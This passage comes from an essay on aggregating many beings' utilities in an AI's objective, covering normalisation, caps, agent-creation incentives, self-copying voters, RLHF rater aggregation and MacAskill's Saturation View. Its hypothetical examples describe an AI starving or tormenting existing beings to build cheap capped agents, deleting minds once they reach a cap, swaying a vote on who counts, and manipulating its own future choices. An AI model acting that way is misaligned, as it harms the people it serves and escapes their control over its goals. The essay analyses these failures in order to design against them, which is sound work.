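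| Method | Carol's everyday wishes compared with Dan's | Her special wish compared with everything Dan wants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1% | 0.99 times |
| Equal variance, special wish has an even chance | 1% | About the same |
| Equal variance, special wish has one chance in a million | 98% | 97 times |

In the last row, Carol keeps almost all her influence over apples, but her special wish now outweighs Dan's entire range, so the AI would grant it if it could, even if Dan lost everything. An outcome with prior probability p can be about 1/√p standard deviations from a person's mean, so equalising variance sets no fixed cap on how much one person can add. A designer who wants to stop utility monsters therefore has a reason to prefer a common range, despite its other faults.

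The method in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* avoids part of the problem by using only the expected utilities that the AI's choices could produce. If the AI can change the chance of an odd number of stars by at most one in a million, Carol's range is about 1.0001 and her everyday wishes count for nearly as much as Dan's. If it can change the chance by one in a hundred, her range is 1.99 and those wishes count for about half as much as his. If it has complete control over the stars, they again count for only a hundredth as much. Carol would therefore lose influence over her daily life as the AI became more powerful.

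Readers of that post discuss setting the scale with familiar things, such as a dollar or a small share of everything a person owns. Carol and Dan would then have equal weight in everyday matters, but Carol's wish about the stars would count for 99 units, with no cap. A hard cap of 2 units would make the weight of her other wishes depend, strangely, on the number of stars. Apples for her would count in full if that number is even, but for nothing if it is already odd, because she would be far above the cap. To avoid this, the designer would have to cap her wish about the stars separately, which requires a way to divide her utility into parts.

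Few people care about the number of stars, but many hold what psychologists call sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. Baum gives the example of one person who thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. An AI might find that both views have infinite strength. Baum notes that the AI could refuse to accept infinite strength, but this would distort what these people believe. Giving everyone the same range also reduces these people's say in everything else, as it does Carol's.

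### Mild preferences and exaggerated ones

Stretching everyone's utility to fill the same range inflates mild preferences. Suppose Erin's welfare can change by at most 1 unit whatever the AI does, while Frank's can change by 100 because he has a painful illness. The AI would choose to give Erin 0.02 units, which is 2% of her range, over giving Frank 1 unit, which is fifty times as large but only 1% of his range. A person's influence also jumps from nothing to the full range when they go from complete indifference to the faintest preference.

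Hibbard's objective avoids this because it limits scores to the range from 0 to 1 without stretching them to fill it. If Erin scores every future between 0.49 and 0.51, she can change the sum by at most 0.02, while Frank can change it by 1 if he uses the whole range. As Hibbard notes, someone who gives every future the same score has no effect on the AI's choices. But this gives less influence to people who score cautiously, and Erin can multiply hers by fifty by reporting 0 and 1.

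A common range removes that incentive, since stretching undoes any exaggeration that multiplies all of a person's numbers equally. But stretching can't undo a change in their relative sizes. Suppose Grace's true scores for three futures are 1, 0.6 and 0. Everyone else's scores add up to 5 for the first, 5.7 for the second and almost nothing for the third. If Grace is honest, the second future wins by 6.3 to 6. If she gives the second future a 0, the first wins by 6 to 5.7.

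If everyone does this, people report only 0s and 1s, and the AI learns nothing about the strength of their preferences. Hibbard's AI questions simulated people, but an accurate simulation of Grace would exaggerate if Grace would in the same situation. Even if she couldn't lie, she could gain influence by learning to hate every future except her favourite.

Equalising variance makes Grace's exaggeration less effective, but doesn't prevent it. By exaggerating, she still widens the gap between her first and second futures from 0.97 to 2.12 standard deviations, while the gap between her second and third falls from 1.46 to 0. Losing the second gap doesn't hurt her because she knows the third future can't win. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, equalising variance gives some protection when people don't know what others want, but no reasonable method is completely immune to lying.

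### Pooled preferences in language models

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences when they train on comparisons between pairs of answers. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to train on a reward that adds up users' utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether ordinary training achieves this, and defines a method's distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the trained model provides.

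Pooled comparisons partly reflect how strong people's preferences are, because people choose less consistently when they care less. In the usual model, the probability that someone chooses one answer over another is the sigmoid of the difference in utility between them, the same function that Fu and colleagues applied to rewards. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer X by 1 unit and 40% prefer answer Y by 10. The first group chooses X only 73% of the time, while the second almost always chooses Y. Overall, Y wins 56% of comparisons, although most users prefer X.

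This works only up to a point, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. If 80% of users prefer X by 1 unit and 20% prefer Y by 1,000, X wins 58% of comparisons. A model trained to give the winning answer then provides an average utility of 0.8 instead of the 200 that Y would provide, a distortion of 250. A person's influence on each comparison therefore levels off as their preference gets stronger, though a person who makes more comparisons still counts for more.

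Developers may not have chosen this rule deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences, not the preferences of society. The survey lists more explicit alternatives, including MaxMin-RLHF, which focuses on the people served worst, as does the Rawlsian rule that Hibbard rejected. It cautions that some of this work has appeared only in preprints.

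*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments by Ali and colleagues in which the rating scale and the treatment of disagreements also changed how the trained models behaved. Raters may also misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues on "strategyproof" training, which would give raters no incentive to do so.

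Honest raters can cause errors as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes experiments on two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. The inconsistencies leaned in a particular direction, so averaging over more raters of the same kind wouldn't cancel them out, contrary to what Hibbard expected.

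## Making many agents that each count for the maximum

A cap on how much each individual can add to an AI's score does not limit the number of individuals. An AI that can build agents can therefore raise its score by building more of them, and the people the cap was meant to protect may end up with as little as before.

### A thousand small monsters

With a hard cap of 10 units, the monster in the apple example needs only a tenth of an apple to reach the cap, so the ten beings score 100 with 9.9 apples left over. If the AI can build more monsters without using resources, the spare apples can bring 99 of them to the cap and add 990 to the total. The AI can raise the total further by taking the ordinary beings' apples, because the ten apples needed to bring one ordinary being to the cap are enough for a hundred monsters. With all 100 apples, it can feed 1,000 monsters and score 1,000 × 10 =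 10,000.

The single monster also scored 10,000 without a cap. The cap doesn't lower the total because the AI never gives any monster more than can count under the cap. The nine ordinary beings get nothing in either case.

Building an agent would normally use up resources, say k apples. Each new monster then takes 0.1 + k apples and adds 10 units, so 100 apples yield a total of 1,000/(0.1 + k) units.

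| Apples needed to build one agent (k) | New agents from 100 apples | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4.9 | 20 | 200 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 100 |

An ordinary being needs ten apples to add 10 units to the score. A new monster needs fewer in total if k, the number of apples it takes to build one, is below 9.9. The score then rises more if the apples go to new monsters. To prevent this, building a monster would have to take at least 99 times as many apples as feeding it.

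This works only if the new agents are efficient. Another ordinary being would need ten apples in addition to the resources used to build it, so under a hard cap the AI gains nothing by starving one ordinary being to create another.

Digital minds might be efficient enough to run in large numbers. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, one person's energy would support 120 digital minds. If they all reached the cap, together they would count for 120 times as much as the person.

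Reusing hardware could further reduce the resources needed to make each agent. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a fully formed copy of a newer mind could immediately replace a deleted one, and expect economic pressure to encourage this. A hard cap on lifetime utility would add to that pressure, because once an agent has had its 10 units, the AI gains nothing by keeping it alive and does best to delete it and start another on the same computer.

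### Why splitting never loses

The same thing happens with many other objectives. Let f(r) be what an agent adds to the score when it gets an amount r of some resource. Suppose f is concave and f(0) = 0, so an agent with no resources adds nothing. The AI has an amount R and can give it all to one agent or divide it equally among n agents.

A concave curve never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The line from the origin to the point (R, f(R)) has a height of f(R)/n at R/n, so

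f(R/n) ≥ f(R)/n

Multiplying both sides by n gives

n × f(R/n) ≥ f(R)

The n agents together add at least as much as the single agent would. If m agents already share the resource, drawing the line to R/m instead shows that sharing it among more agents would never reduce the total they add.

If utility is proportional to resources, this applies to all the caps discussed earlier and to the logarithm and square root. Under a plain sum, f is a straight line and the two sides are equal, so the AI is indifferent between one monster eating 100 apples and a thousand monsters sharing them. A hard cap makes it prefer several monsters once a single one would exceed the cap. A saturating cap makes it prefer more agents no matter how small their shares already are. Adding a cap therefore gives the AI a new reason to create more agents.

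The proof doesn't cover minds that become more efficient as they grow. Suppose the AI has 100 apples, and a mind's utility is the square of the number of apples it runs on. If the AI maximises a plain sum, it does best with one giant mind, which gets 10,000 units. With a hard cap of 100 units per mind, it does best with ten minds that have ten apples each, for a total of 1,000. The cap reduces the total here, but the AI still builds as many minds as it can bring to the maximum.

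### How well the new agents live

The kind of cap affects how well the new agents live. If building an agent takes any resources, an AI with a hard cap gives each one exactly enough to reach the maximum, because stopping halfway would mean building two agents for the same score. If building takes no resources, the AI is indifferent between a thousand monsters with a tenth of an apple each and a million with a ten-thousandth of an apple each, since both score 10,000.

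With a saturating cap, the AI prefers to spread resources thinly. Suppose an agent with r units of resources adds f(r) = r/(r + 10) to the total, which can never reach 1, and the AI has 1,000 units. If creating agents uses no resources, n agents with equal shares add 100n/(n + 100) in total. One agent adds about 0.99, a hundred add 50, and ten thousand add about 99, with only a tenth of a unit each. Another agent always raises the total, so no number of agents is best, and each agent's share shrinks towards zero as the number grows.

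A fixed overhead per agent stops this process before the shares disappear. If each agent uses up 10 units before it gets anything for itself, n agents are left with 1,000/n − 10 units each. Each agent then adds 1 − n/100 to the total, which is n − n²/100.

| Agents | Resource for each, after overhead | Each agent adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 9.00 |
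| 25 | 30 | 0.75 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| 75 | 3.3 | 0.25 | 18.75 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The AI does best with fifty agents, each at half the maximum.

For an overhead of k units per agent, the best share r maximizes the score per unit used, r/((r + 10)(r + k)), which gives r = √(10k). If the overhead falls from 10 units to 0.1, the best share falls from 10 units to 1, and the AI builds about 909 agents that each add only 9% of the maximum. Reducing the overhead, for example through cheaper computers, would therefore lead to more agents with worse lives.

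Under a hard cap, cheaper computers would lead an AI to make more agents but would not change what their lives are like. A designer who expects an AI to build agents therefore has a reason to prefer a hard cap, despite Stroppa's objection to its sudden threshold. The cap still has to be high enough that a life at the maximum is good.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

A crowd of agents with almost nothing each resembles the population in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population there is a better one made up only of lives barely worth living. Summing individual contributions implies this, whether or not each contribution is capped, as long as every life worth living adds something. If a life barely worth living adds 0.01, enough such lives will exceed any total. Stroppa suggests adding a critical level, which avoids the conclusion because such lives then don't raise the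 total.

The Repugnant Conclusion is a claim about which population is better, and doesn't determine which one an AI would build with limited resources. If utility is proportional to resources and each agent has an overhead, an AI that maximises a plain sum builds as few agents as possible and gives each a lot of resources. An AI that applies a saturating cap to each agent's utility builds many agents instead, if the overhead is small. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion as an abstract ranking might still not want an AI to act on it.

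The ranking is also difficult to reject, because of the Mere Addition Paradox. William MacAskill discusses it in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft on the website of the research organisation Forethought. The argument starts with 1,000 people who have a utility of 100 each. Raising them all to 101 and adding a million people with a utility of 1 seems to make things no worse, since everyone who already existed is better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Giving all 1,001,000 people a utility of 1.2 then seems to be an improvement, since it raises the total from 1,101,000 to 1,201,200 and removes all inequality. Together, these steps imply that 1,001,000 people at 1.2 are better than 1,000 people at 100. With more newcomers at lower levels, each person's utility in the final population can be as close to zero as we like.

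Anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has to reject one of these steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. Both steps count as improvements under a sum of capped utilities with no critical level. MacAskill rejects the principles behind them when the new population is much less varied than the old one.

New agents can also outweigh suffering. In the version of the apple example with free monsters, the nine ordinary beings have no apples and count for 0. If the objective has a floor of −10 for each being, tormenting all nine lowers the total by at most 90. One extra apple would feed ten more monsters and add 100, so the AI would torment all nine to get it. Without a floor, the torment could count for more, but enough monsters would still outweigh it.

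### People who copy themselves

In the cases so far, the AI creates the agents because its objective rewards it for doing so. People might also create them to get a bigger say in what the AI does, even if the AI has no reason to want more agents.

Suppose an AI uses Hibbard's objective, which averages everyone's scores, each between 0 and 1. Alice wants a park, and the other nine people in her town want a road. Each person gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the alternative, so the road wins with an average of 0.9. Alice then makes nine copies of herself, and the park wins with ten supporters out of nineteen. The AI would not have made these copies itself, because they lower its best available score from 0.9 to 0.53.

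Large-scale copying could also overwhelm political institutions. According to Shulman and Bostrom, if digital minds became the overwhelming majority, democratic principles would give them control of taxes and property law. If digital minds also had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

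Computer scientists have studied a related problem online, where one agent can take part many times in an auction, rating system or election by using false identifiers (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010, *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*). A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody benefits from taking part more than once.

This is a severe restriction when creating extra identities takes no money or effort. Suppose a rule sets the park's probability of winning for each possible vote count. Once the park has at least one vote, another vote for it must never raise that probability, or a supporter would gain by voting twice. Another vote must never lower the probability either, or some supporters would do better by not voting. So if each option has at least one vote, the park's probability of winning can't depend on the vote counts. A rule that treats both options alike then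 has to toss a coin, even if a million people want the park and only one wants the road.

In *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, Wagman and Conitzer (2014) show that some negative results of this kind no longer hold if each extra identity has a cost, even a small one. For example, suppose winning is worth 1 unit to each voter and an extra identity costs 0.01. A rule could start each option at a 50% chance and raise the leading option's chance by one percentage point for each vote in its lead. Fifty false votes could turn an even chance into a certain win, but the voter would gain half a unit and spend half a unit, so nobody would profit from it. Among 1,000 honest voters, a majority of 525 would lead by fifty votes and always win.

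The protection depends on the stakes, since someone who valued winning at 100 units would buy the fifty votes. It also weakens as identities become cheaper, just as the ordinary beings lose their apples when building agents takes few resources.

Checking identities is another option, though Conitzer and Yokoo note that organisations that want as many users as possible are reluctant to adopt measures that put people off. A check can expose a false account because no separate person is behind it, but it wouldn't expose Alice's copies in the same way, since each may be a real individual with interests of its own.

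Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made by illegal mass-replication might have the same moral status as other minds but less political power. That works for elections, where a person's voting power is separate from how much their welfare counts. In an objective that adds up utilities, a single weight determines both. If the AI gives each of Alice's ten versions a tenth of the normal weight so that they can't outvote the town, it also counts each one's hunger a tenth as much.

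### What counts as one agent

An AI that caps each individual's utility has to determine where one individual ends and another begins. A plain sum doesn't require this. If two computers each run a mind with 10 units of utility, the plain sum is 20, whether the minds are two people or one person running twice. Under a hard cap of 10 per person, the total is 20 for two people and 10 for one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the original.

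Bostrom and Shulman hold that two independent runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. This is a claim about the amount of experience, and it doesn't settle how many individuals are having it. If every run counts as a separate individual, the AI can double its score by running each mind on a second computer. If identical runs count as one individual, the AI can still raise its score by making each copy slightly different, perhaps by changing the colour of its bedroom. The designer could require larger differences, but the AI would then make copies that differed just enough to count separately.

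Speed raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a computer can run either one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed, and each year of experience is worth 0.1 units. Both arrangements produce 100 units per calendar year. The table shows how much each adds to the score over a century under different caps.

| Limit on each individual | One fast mind | A thousand slow minds |
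|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 units per calendar year | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 units per lifetime | 10 | 10,000 |

With the lifetime cap, the fast mind reaches its limit after about five weeks. The AI could then delete it and start another, and a thousand such minds in succession would also score 10,000. With the yearly cap, a fast mind reaches its limit after about nine hours each year. The AI could then pause it until the next year and run others in turn, and a thousand fast minds sharing the computer would also score 10,000. Under either cap, the AI gains by dividing the same amount of experience among more minds.

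An AI might also split an existing mind. If Alice is a digital mind with a utility of 20, she counts for only 10 under a cap of 10. If the AI splits her into two people with a utility of 10 each, they count for 20, even though the split creates no extra happiness.

Other theories also depend on how many lives there are. Critical-set views, which include the critical-level views that Stroppa discusses, subtract a constant from the welfare of each life. With a constant of 10, one life with 100 units counts for 90, while two lives with 50 each count for 80 in total. Subtracting a positive constant therefore penalises the AI for counting one life as two, whereas a cap rewards it. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley argues that questions about when two lives are one give us a reason to reject critical-set views in favour of the plain total. The argument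 seems to count against per-individual caps too, since they also depend on when two lives are one.

Some philosophers hold the multiple-occupancy view, which says that if a person is going to divide in two, there were two people all along, sharing a body until the division. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan argue that this view leads to a new kind of utility monster when combined with a plausible way of adding up value and the principle that we should always bring about the best outcome. For example, if Alice will one day divide into a million people, then a million people have her headache this morning. A per-individual cap doesn't help, because each of the million has a separate cap. An AI could even make a dinner Alice ate last week count a million times by arranging for her to divide into a million people next week.

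### Whether a thousand happy agents are a defect

A defender of the cap might say that an AI that creates the thousand monsters has done something good, because it has filled the world with flourishing agents. On this view, Nozick's example is disturbing because one being takes everything, but here a thousand beings each get the most utility that the objective counts for any one agent. Stroppa wanted enough people with good lives to outweigh any single Monster, and a capped sum ensures that they do.

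The reply is somewhat persuasive under a hard cap set at the level of an excellent life, but much less so under a saturating cap, which may leave each agent with almost nothing.

It also assumes that creating happy beings is as good as helping those who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom quote a slogan based on the work of the philosopher Jan Narveson, that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, the AI had no moral reason to create the monsters, so the nine ordinary beings lost their food for no moral gain. But the strict version implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, so most people would reject it. A milder version gives existing people extra weight. In the apple example, this protects the ordinary beings only if the weight is more than 100 when building an agent uses no apples, or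 more than 10 when it uses 0.9 apples.

The AI might also be wrong about whether the new agents are flourishing. It would look for whatever scores 10 units using the fewest resources, and a mind that gets this score only because of a mistake in the AI's measure of utility could need very few. If all thousand agents have the same design, the AI makes the same mistake about every one of them, whereas it would probably be right about some agents in a varied population.

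MacAskill's objection applies even if every agent really flourishes. Suppose the AI has 100 apples, and one design of agent reaches the cap with 0.1 apples while another needs 0.101. The AI will build a thousand agents of the first design, because the apples would support only 990 of the second, so a 1% difference is enough to exclude every other kind of life. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem and notes that almost all existing theories of population ethics face it.

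He derives it from two widely accepted principles, Pareto and Anonymity. Under Pareto, a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. If three people lead very different lives, with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10, then by Pareto it would be better if all three were at 10. By Anonymity, that world is as good as one with three identical copies of the happiest person. The world with the copies is therefore better than the original one.

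MacAskill finds this hard to accept. He asks us to imagine a world that repeats a single moment endlessly, so that another moment, more wonderful than anything people have ever experienced, never happens because it is very slightly worse. He also observes that most of us wouldn't choose to relive our best experience forever, even if we could never get bored, and that the first person to reach the South Pole achieved more than the thousandth.

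Variety also helps people learn and protects against mistakes about what is valuable. MacAskill accepts that these practical benefits explain part of our preference for variety, but doubts they explain all of it. The comparison with a single life seems to be his weakest argument, because someone who relives one experience forever misses all the others, while each copy in a world of copies can have a full and varied life. The case of the wonderful moment that never happens is harder to dismiss.

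Treating identical copies as one individual wouldn't satisfy him, because an AI could give each copy a bedroom of a different colour and keep making more. He proposes limiting how much value can come from similar types of experience, whoever has them. But valuing variety wouldn't necessarily protect ordinary people. A world with a thousand very different monsters would be varied, and the nine ordinary beings might still have no apples.

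## Rules that stop value from growing with the number of agents

An AI that adds up capped utilities scores higher for every agent it brings to the cap, so it may build efficient new agents and leave ordinary people with nothing. A designer could try to prevent this by changing how the objective combines individuals' utilities or which individuals it counts. A simple test for such a rule is whether adding another agent at the cap still raises the score.

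### Averages and critical levels

An average of capped utilities cannot exceed the cap, however many agents exist. But adding an agent at the cap raises the average whenever anyone else is below the cap. Suppose ten people each score 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI adds ninety agents who each score 1, the average rises to (10 × 0.6 + 90 × 1)/100 = 0.96, although the ten people are no better off.

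The ordinary beings may even end up worse off. Suppose the apple example has only 50 apples and a hard cap of 10, and building agents takes no resources. If the AI builds no more monsters, it gives the existing one a tenth of an apple and the nine ordinary beings the rest, for an average of 5.99. If it instead builds enough monsters to have 500 and feeds them all 50 apples, the ordinary beings get nothing, but the average rises to 9.82.

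An average can also reward killing. If nine people score 0.8 and a tenth scores 0.1, the average is 0.73. If the AI leaves dead people out of the average, it can raise the score to 0.8 by killing the tenth.

A critical level, which subtracts a fixed amount from what each individual adds, doesn't solve the problem if it is below the cap. With a cap of 10 and a critical level of 4, another agent at the cap still adds 6. The subtraction does reduce the range of cases in which the AI builds new agents. An ordinary being adds 1 unit for each apple it gets, while a new monster adds 6 units and takes 0.1 apples plus the k apples needed to build it. With 100 apples, the AI starves the ordinary beings to build monsters only if k is below 5.9, compared with 9.9 without the critical level.

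A critical level also stops an AI with a saturating cap from dividing its resources among ever more agents. In the earlier example, the AI had 1,000 units of resources, and an agent with r units added r/(r + 10) to the total. When building agents was free, another agent always raised the total. With a critical level of 0.25, the AI does best with 100 agents that have 10 units each.

If the designer raises the critical level to the cap, no new agent can raise the score, and almost every new agent lowers it. With both set at 10, creating a hundred people with a utility of 9 lowers the score by 100, while creating one person with a utility of −50 lowers it by only 60. The AI would rather create one person in torment than a hundred happy people. If it expected everyone in future generations to have a utility below 10, it would try to prevent their births.

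The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named a general version of this result the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of equally bad lives, there is a worse population in which every life is good. Tarsney and Thomas explain that a sum with any positive critical level implies this conclusion.

### Counting only those who already exist

Hibbard's objective averages the scores that people give to possible futures, but it counts only people who are alive when the AI makes its decision. If ten living people each give a future a score of 0.6, the average is 0.6 even if the AI would create ninety happy agents in that future. Hibbard chose this rule so that the AI would have no motive to create humans who are easier to please.

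The rule also works with a capped sum. In the apple example with 100 apples, the AI brings the ten existing beings to the cap, scores 100, and gains nothing by building an eleventh.

Hibbard still counts people in the average after they die, with a score of 0. In the example with nine people at 0.8 and one at 0.1, killing the tenth person then lowers the average from 0.73 to 0.72. Since nobody can score below 0, a person's death never raises their own contribution to the average.

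Killing someone might still increase the sum if it freed resources for others. If the tenth person's share could raise each of the other nine scores from 0.8 to 0.82, the sum would rise from 7.3 to 7.38. The other nine might prevent this by giving low scores to any future that includes the killing, but the rule doesn't guarantee that they would.

Hibbard also considers removing people from the list only after they have died, just before the AI plans its next action. The AI wouldn't kill people to get them off the list, because it would still count them while it was planning. But each removal would change the objective in a way the AI hadn't accounted for in its earlier plans, which is inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Giving the dead a score of 0 avoids this inconsistency.

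A fixed list neglects future people. Suppose one plan would make everyone alive today score 0.90 but leave the Earth uninhabitable in 200 years, while another would make them score 0.89 and keep it habitable. The AI chooses the first plan. Future people affect its choice only if concern for them changes the scores of people alive today. If the list never changed, everyone on it would also eventually die, and the AI would then have no reason to prefer one future to another.

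Hibbard therefore wants the AI to relearn people's values regularly, and asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He suggests that the current members should decide by consensus whom to add to the list. They could add children, as well as beings "created by novel means" whose values deserve to count. The AI still has no motive to create such beings, because it plans using the current list.

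If the vote to add someone to the list has to be unanimous, one person can keep everyone else's children off it. If a majority is enough, six members out of ten can admit a hundred copies of themselves and outvote the other four from then on. People could also copy themselves before the designer draws up the first list.

If new members would receive resources that now go to current ones, an AI that counts only current members does best by persuading them to vote no. Hibbard makes the update part of the AI's definition, so the AI doesn't choose whether to carry it out, but it could still influence the vote.

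### One allotment for all copies

A designer could instead make an original and all its copies share a single allotment. The AI would add up their utilities first, then apply the cap to the total. Suppose the cap is f(r) = r/(r + 10), and there are ten copies with 10 units of utility each. Counted separately, each copy contributes f(10) = 0.5 to the AI's objective, for a total of 5. With a shared allotment, they contribute f(100) ≈ 0.91 in total.

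An eleventh copy with 10 units would raise this to 0.917, but all the copies together can never add more than 1. Giving the 10 units to an existing copy would have the same effect. If building a copy takes any resources, the AI does better to spend them on existing copies.

The same idea stops Alice from winning the vote about the park by copying herself. If she and her nine copies share one score in the average, the road still wins by nine to one.

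This weakens each copy's claim. Suppose nine copies of Alice have 10 units each and a tenth has nothing. Giving the tenth copy 10 units raises the group's contribution from 0.9 to 0.909. Giving 10 units to Bob, who also has nothing but has never been copied, adds 0.5, which is 55 times as much. The tenth copy may be just as hungry as Bob, and she didn't choose to be a copy. An enemy could harm Alice by secretly making a million happy copies of her, because her own needs would then count for almost nothing.

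A shared total also lets one copy's happiness cancel another's suffering. If nine copies have 10 units each and the tenth has −50, the total is 40 and the group adds 0.8, the same as one person with a utility of 40. Canceling makes sense for the good and bad days of a single life, but the suffering copy doesn't benefit from the others' happiness.

The designer also has to say who belongs to the group. If the group consists of everyone copied from the same original, the AI can't get around the rule by giving each copy a bedroom of a different colour. But it can design new minds from scratch, each of which gets its own allotment. A rule based on similarity would cover these minds too, but the designer would need a way to measure how similar two minds are.

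### Making numbers count for less

Another option is the earlier formula that multiplies average utility by 1,000n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of people. According to Tarsney and Thomas, the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced such "variable value" views in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one called Theory X′ in 1989. Alice Blair's limit on how much the number of people can count is similar.

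A variable value view behaves much like a sum when the population is small and like an average when it is large, so adding another agent at the cap still raises the score. With a cap of 10, a million people, each with a utility of 6, score 5,994. If the AI adds nine million agents at the cap, the score rises to 9,599, almost entirely because the average is higher. No population can score more than 10,000, but the AI still has a strong reason to build them.

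Tarsney and Thomas show that averages and variable value views can also behave like sums when there is a large background population, meaning individuals whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the background consists of N individuals with an average utility of c, and an option adds m individuals with a total utility of T. The average then changes by

(Nc + T)/(N + m) − c = (T − cm)/(N + m)

If N is far larger than m, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The AI therefore ranks the options by T − cm, the sum of the new individuals' utilities after subtracting a critical level of c from each. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable value views approach the same ranking. Many views that penalise inequality also come to rank options by a sum, but one that gives more weight to benefits for those who are worse off.

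Even a tiny background can change the AI's choice. In the apple example with 100 apples, a hard cap of 10 and free monsters, the AI can bring all ten existing beings to the cap, for an average of 10. If it starves the nine ordinary beings and feeds 1,000 monsters, the average is 9.91, so it looks after the existing beings. But if there is also one being on a distant planet with a utility of 0, whom the AI can't affect, the averages fall to 9.09 and 9.90, and the AI builds the monsters.

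The real background population is much larger. In the 2020 working version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas assume that 100 billion mammals were alive at any time over the last 66 million years and that a tenth of them died and were replaced each year, which gives a total of about 6.6 × 10^17. Most were small and short-lived, so their average lifetime welfare may have been close to zero. If so, an AI that averages welfare over everyone who has ever lived would rank most options much as it would if it added welfare up instead.

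The published version of the paper illustrates how much this can matter with an example in which ten billion people with an average welfare of 1 face a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people with an average welfare of 2 from existing. If there were no background population, maximising expected average welfare would justify a sacrifice of about 0.000000002 units per person to reduce that risk by one in a billion. With a background population of 10^20 individuals at an average welfare of zero, it would justify about 0.02 units per person, ten million times as much. Maximising expected total welfare would also justify about 0.02 units.

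A designer could tell the AI to ignore the background and average only over individuals who might exist in its future. Tarsney and Thomas object in the working version that this can give agents at different times conflicting goals. Their example also applies to one AI on two successive days. Today it must create either a being with a utility of 0 that dies before tomorrow or a being with a utility of −1 that lives on. Tomorrow it must create either three beings with a utility of 5 or one with a utility of 6.

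| Created today | Choice tomorrow | Average as judged today | Average as judged tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the AI creates the being at 0 today, tomorrow it will ignore that being and choose the one at 6, for an average of 3 by today's standard. If it creates the miserable being instead, tomorrow it will choose the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. It therefore creates the miserable being to influence its own later choice. Creating the being at 0 and then the three at 5 would have been better by both days' standards, but the AI can't do this unless it can commit today to tomorrow's choice.

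Other agents can exploit a non-additive objective too. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy wants to maximise average welfare, while everyone in the Andromeda galaxy wants to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland, short lives and send us proof. We would then have a background population with average welfare near zero, and would act much as the Andromedans wished. Tarsney and Thomas doubt that agents have many real opportunities to do this, because the existing background population may already be too large for anyone to change its average.

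### The Saturation View

In his Forethought draft of April 2026, MacAskill proposes the Saturation View, which makes similar experiences count for less the more of them there are. It begins with a map of all possible types of experience, with similar types close together. A type's position depends on qualities such as complexity or whether the experience is one of awe or affection. How good an experience is doesn't affect its type.

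Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own position and to nearby ones, in proportion to how good it is. A saturating cap, φ, then turns the total intensity at each position into value. The AI does the same calculation separately for bad experiences, and the score is

V = Σ φ(good intensity) − Σ φ(bad intensity)

where each sum runs over the whole map (on a continuous map, the sums become integrals). MacAskill compares this to lighting a colour wheel with many small lamps. Extra current makes a big difference where the wheel is dark, but hardly any where it is already bright.

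His simplified example has nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid, and uses φ(x) = x/(x + 1). The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, which affect only that cell. Every other experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all neighbouring cells, including diagonal ones. The population has two "red" experiences worth 3 and 5, a "purple" one worth 6, and a "turquoise" one worth −4. Suppose red is in a corner, purple is next to it in the middle of a side, and turquoise is in another corner.

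1. The red experiences are worth 8 in total, which gives 2 units of intensity to each of four cells.
2. The purple experience gives 1 unit to each of six cells, including all four of the red ones.
3. Four cells now have a good intensity of 3 and two have 1. Their value is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.
4. The turquoise experience gives 1 unit of bad intensity to each of four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2.
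5. The score is 4 − 2 = 2.

Copies add very little in this example. If a thousand identical agents have experiences worth 10 each, all of one corner type, they score 3.9984. Another thousand would add only 0.0008. A single agent with an experience worth 10 in the opposite corner would add 2.14. However many agents there are, experiences of one type can't score more than 6, while a population with every type can come close to 9.

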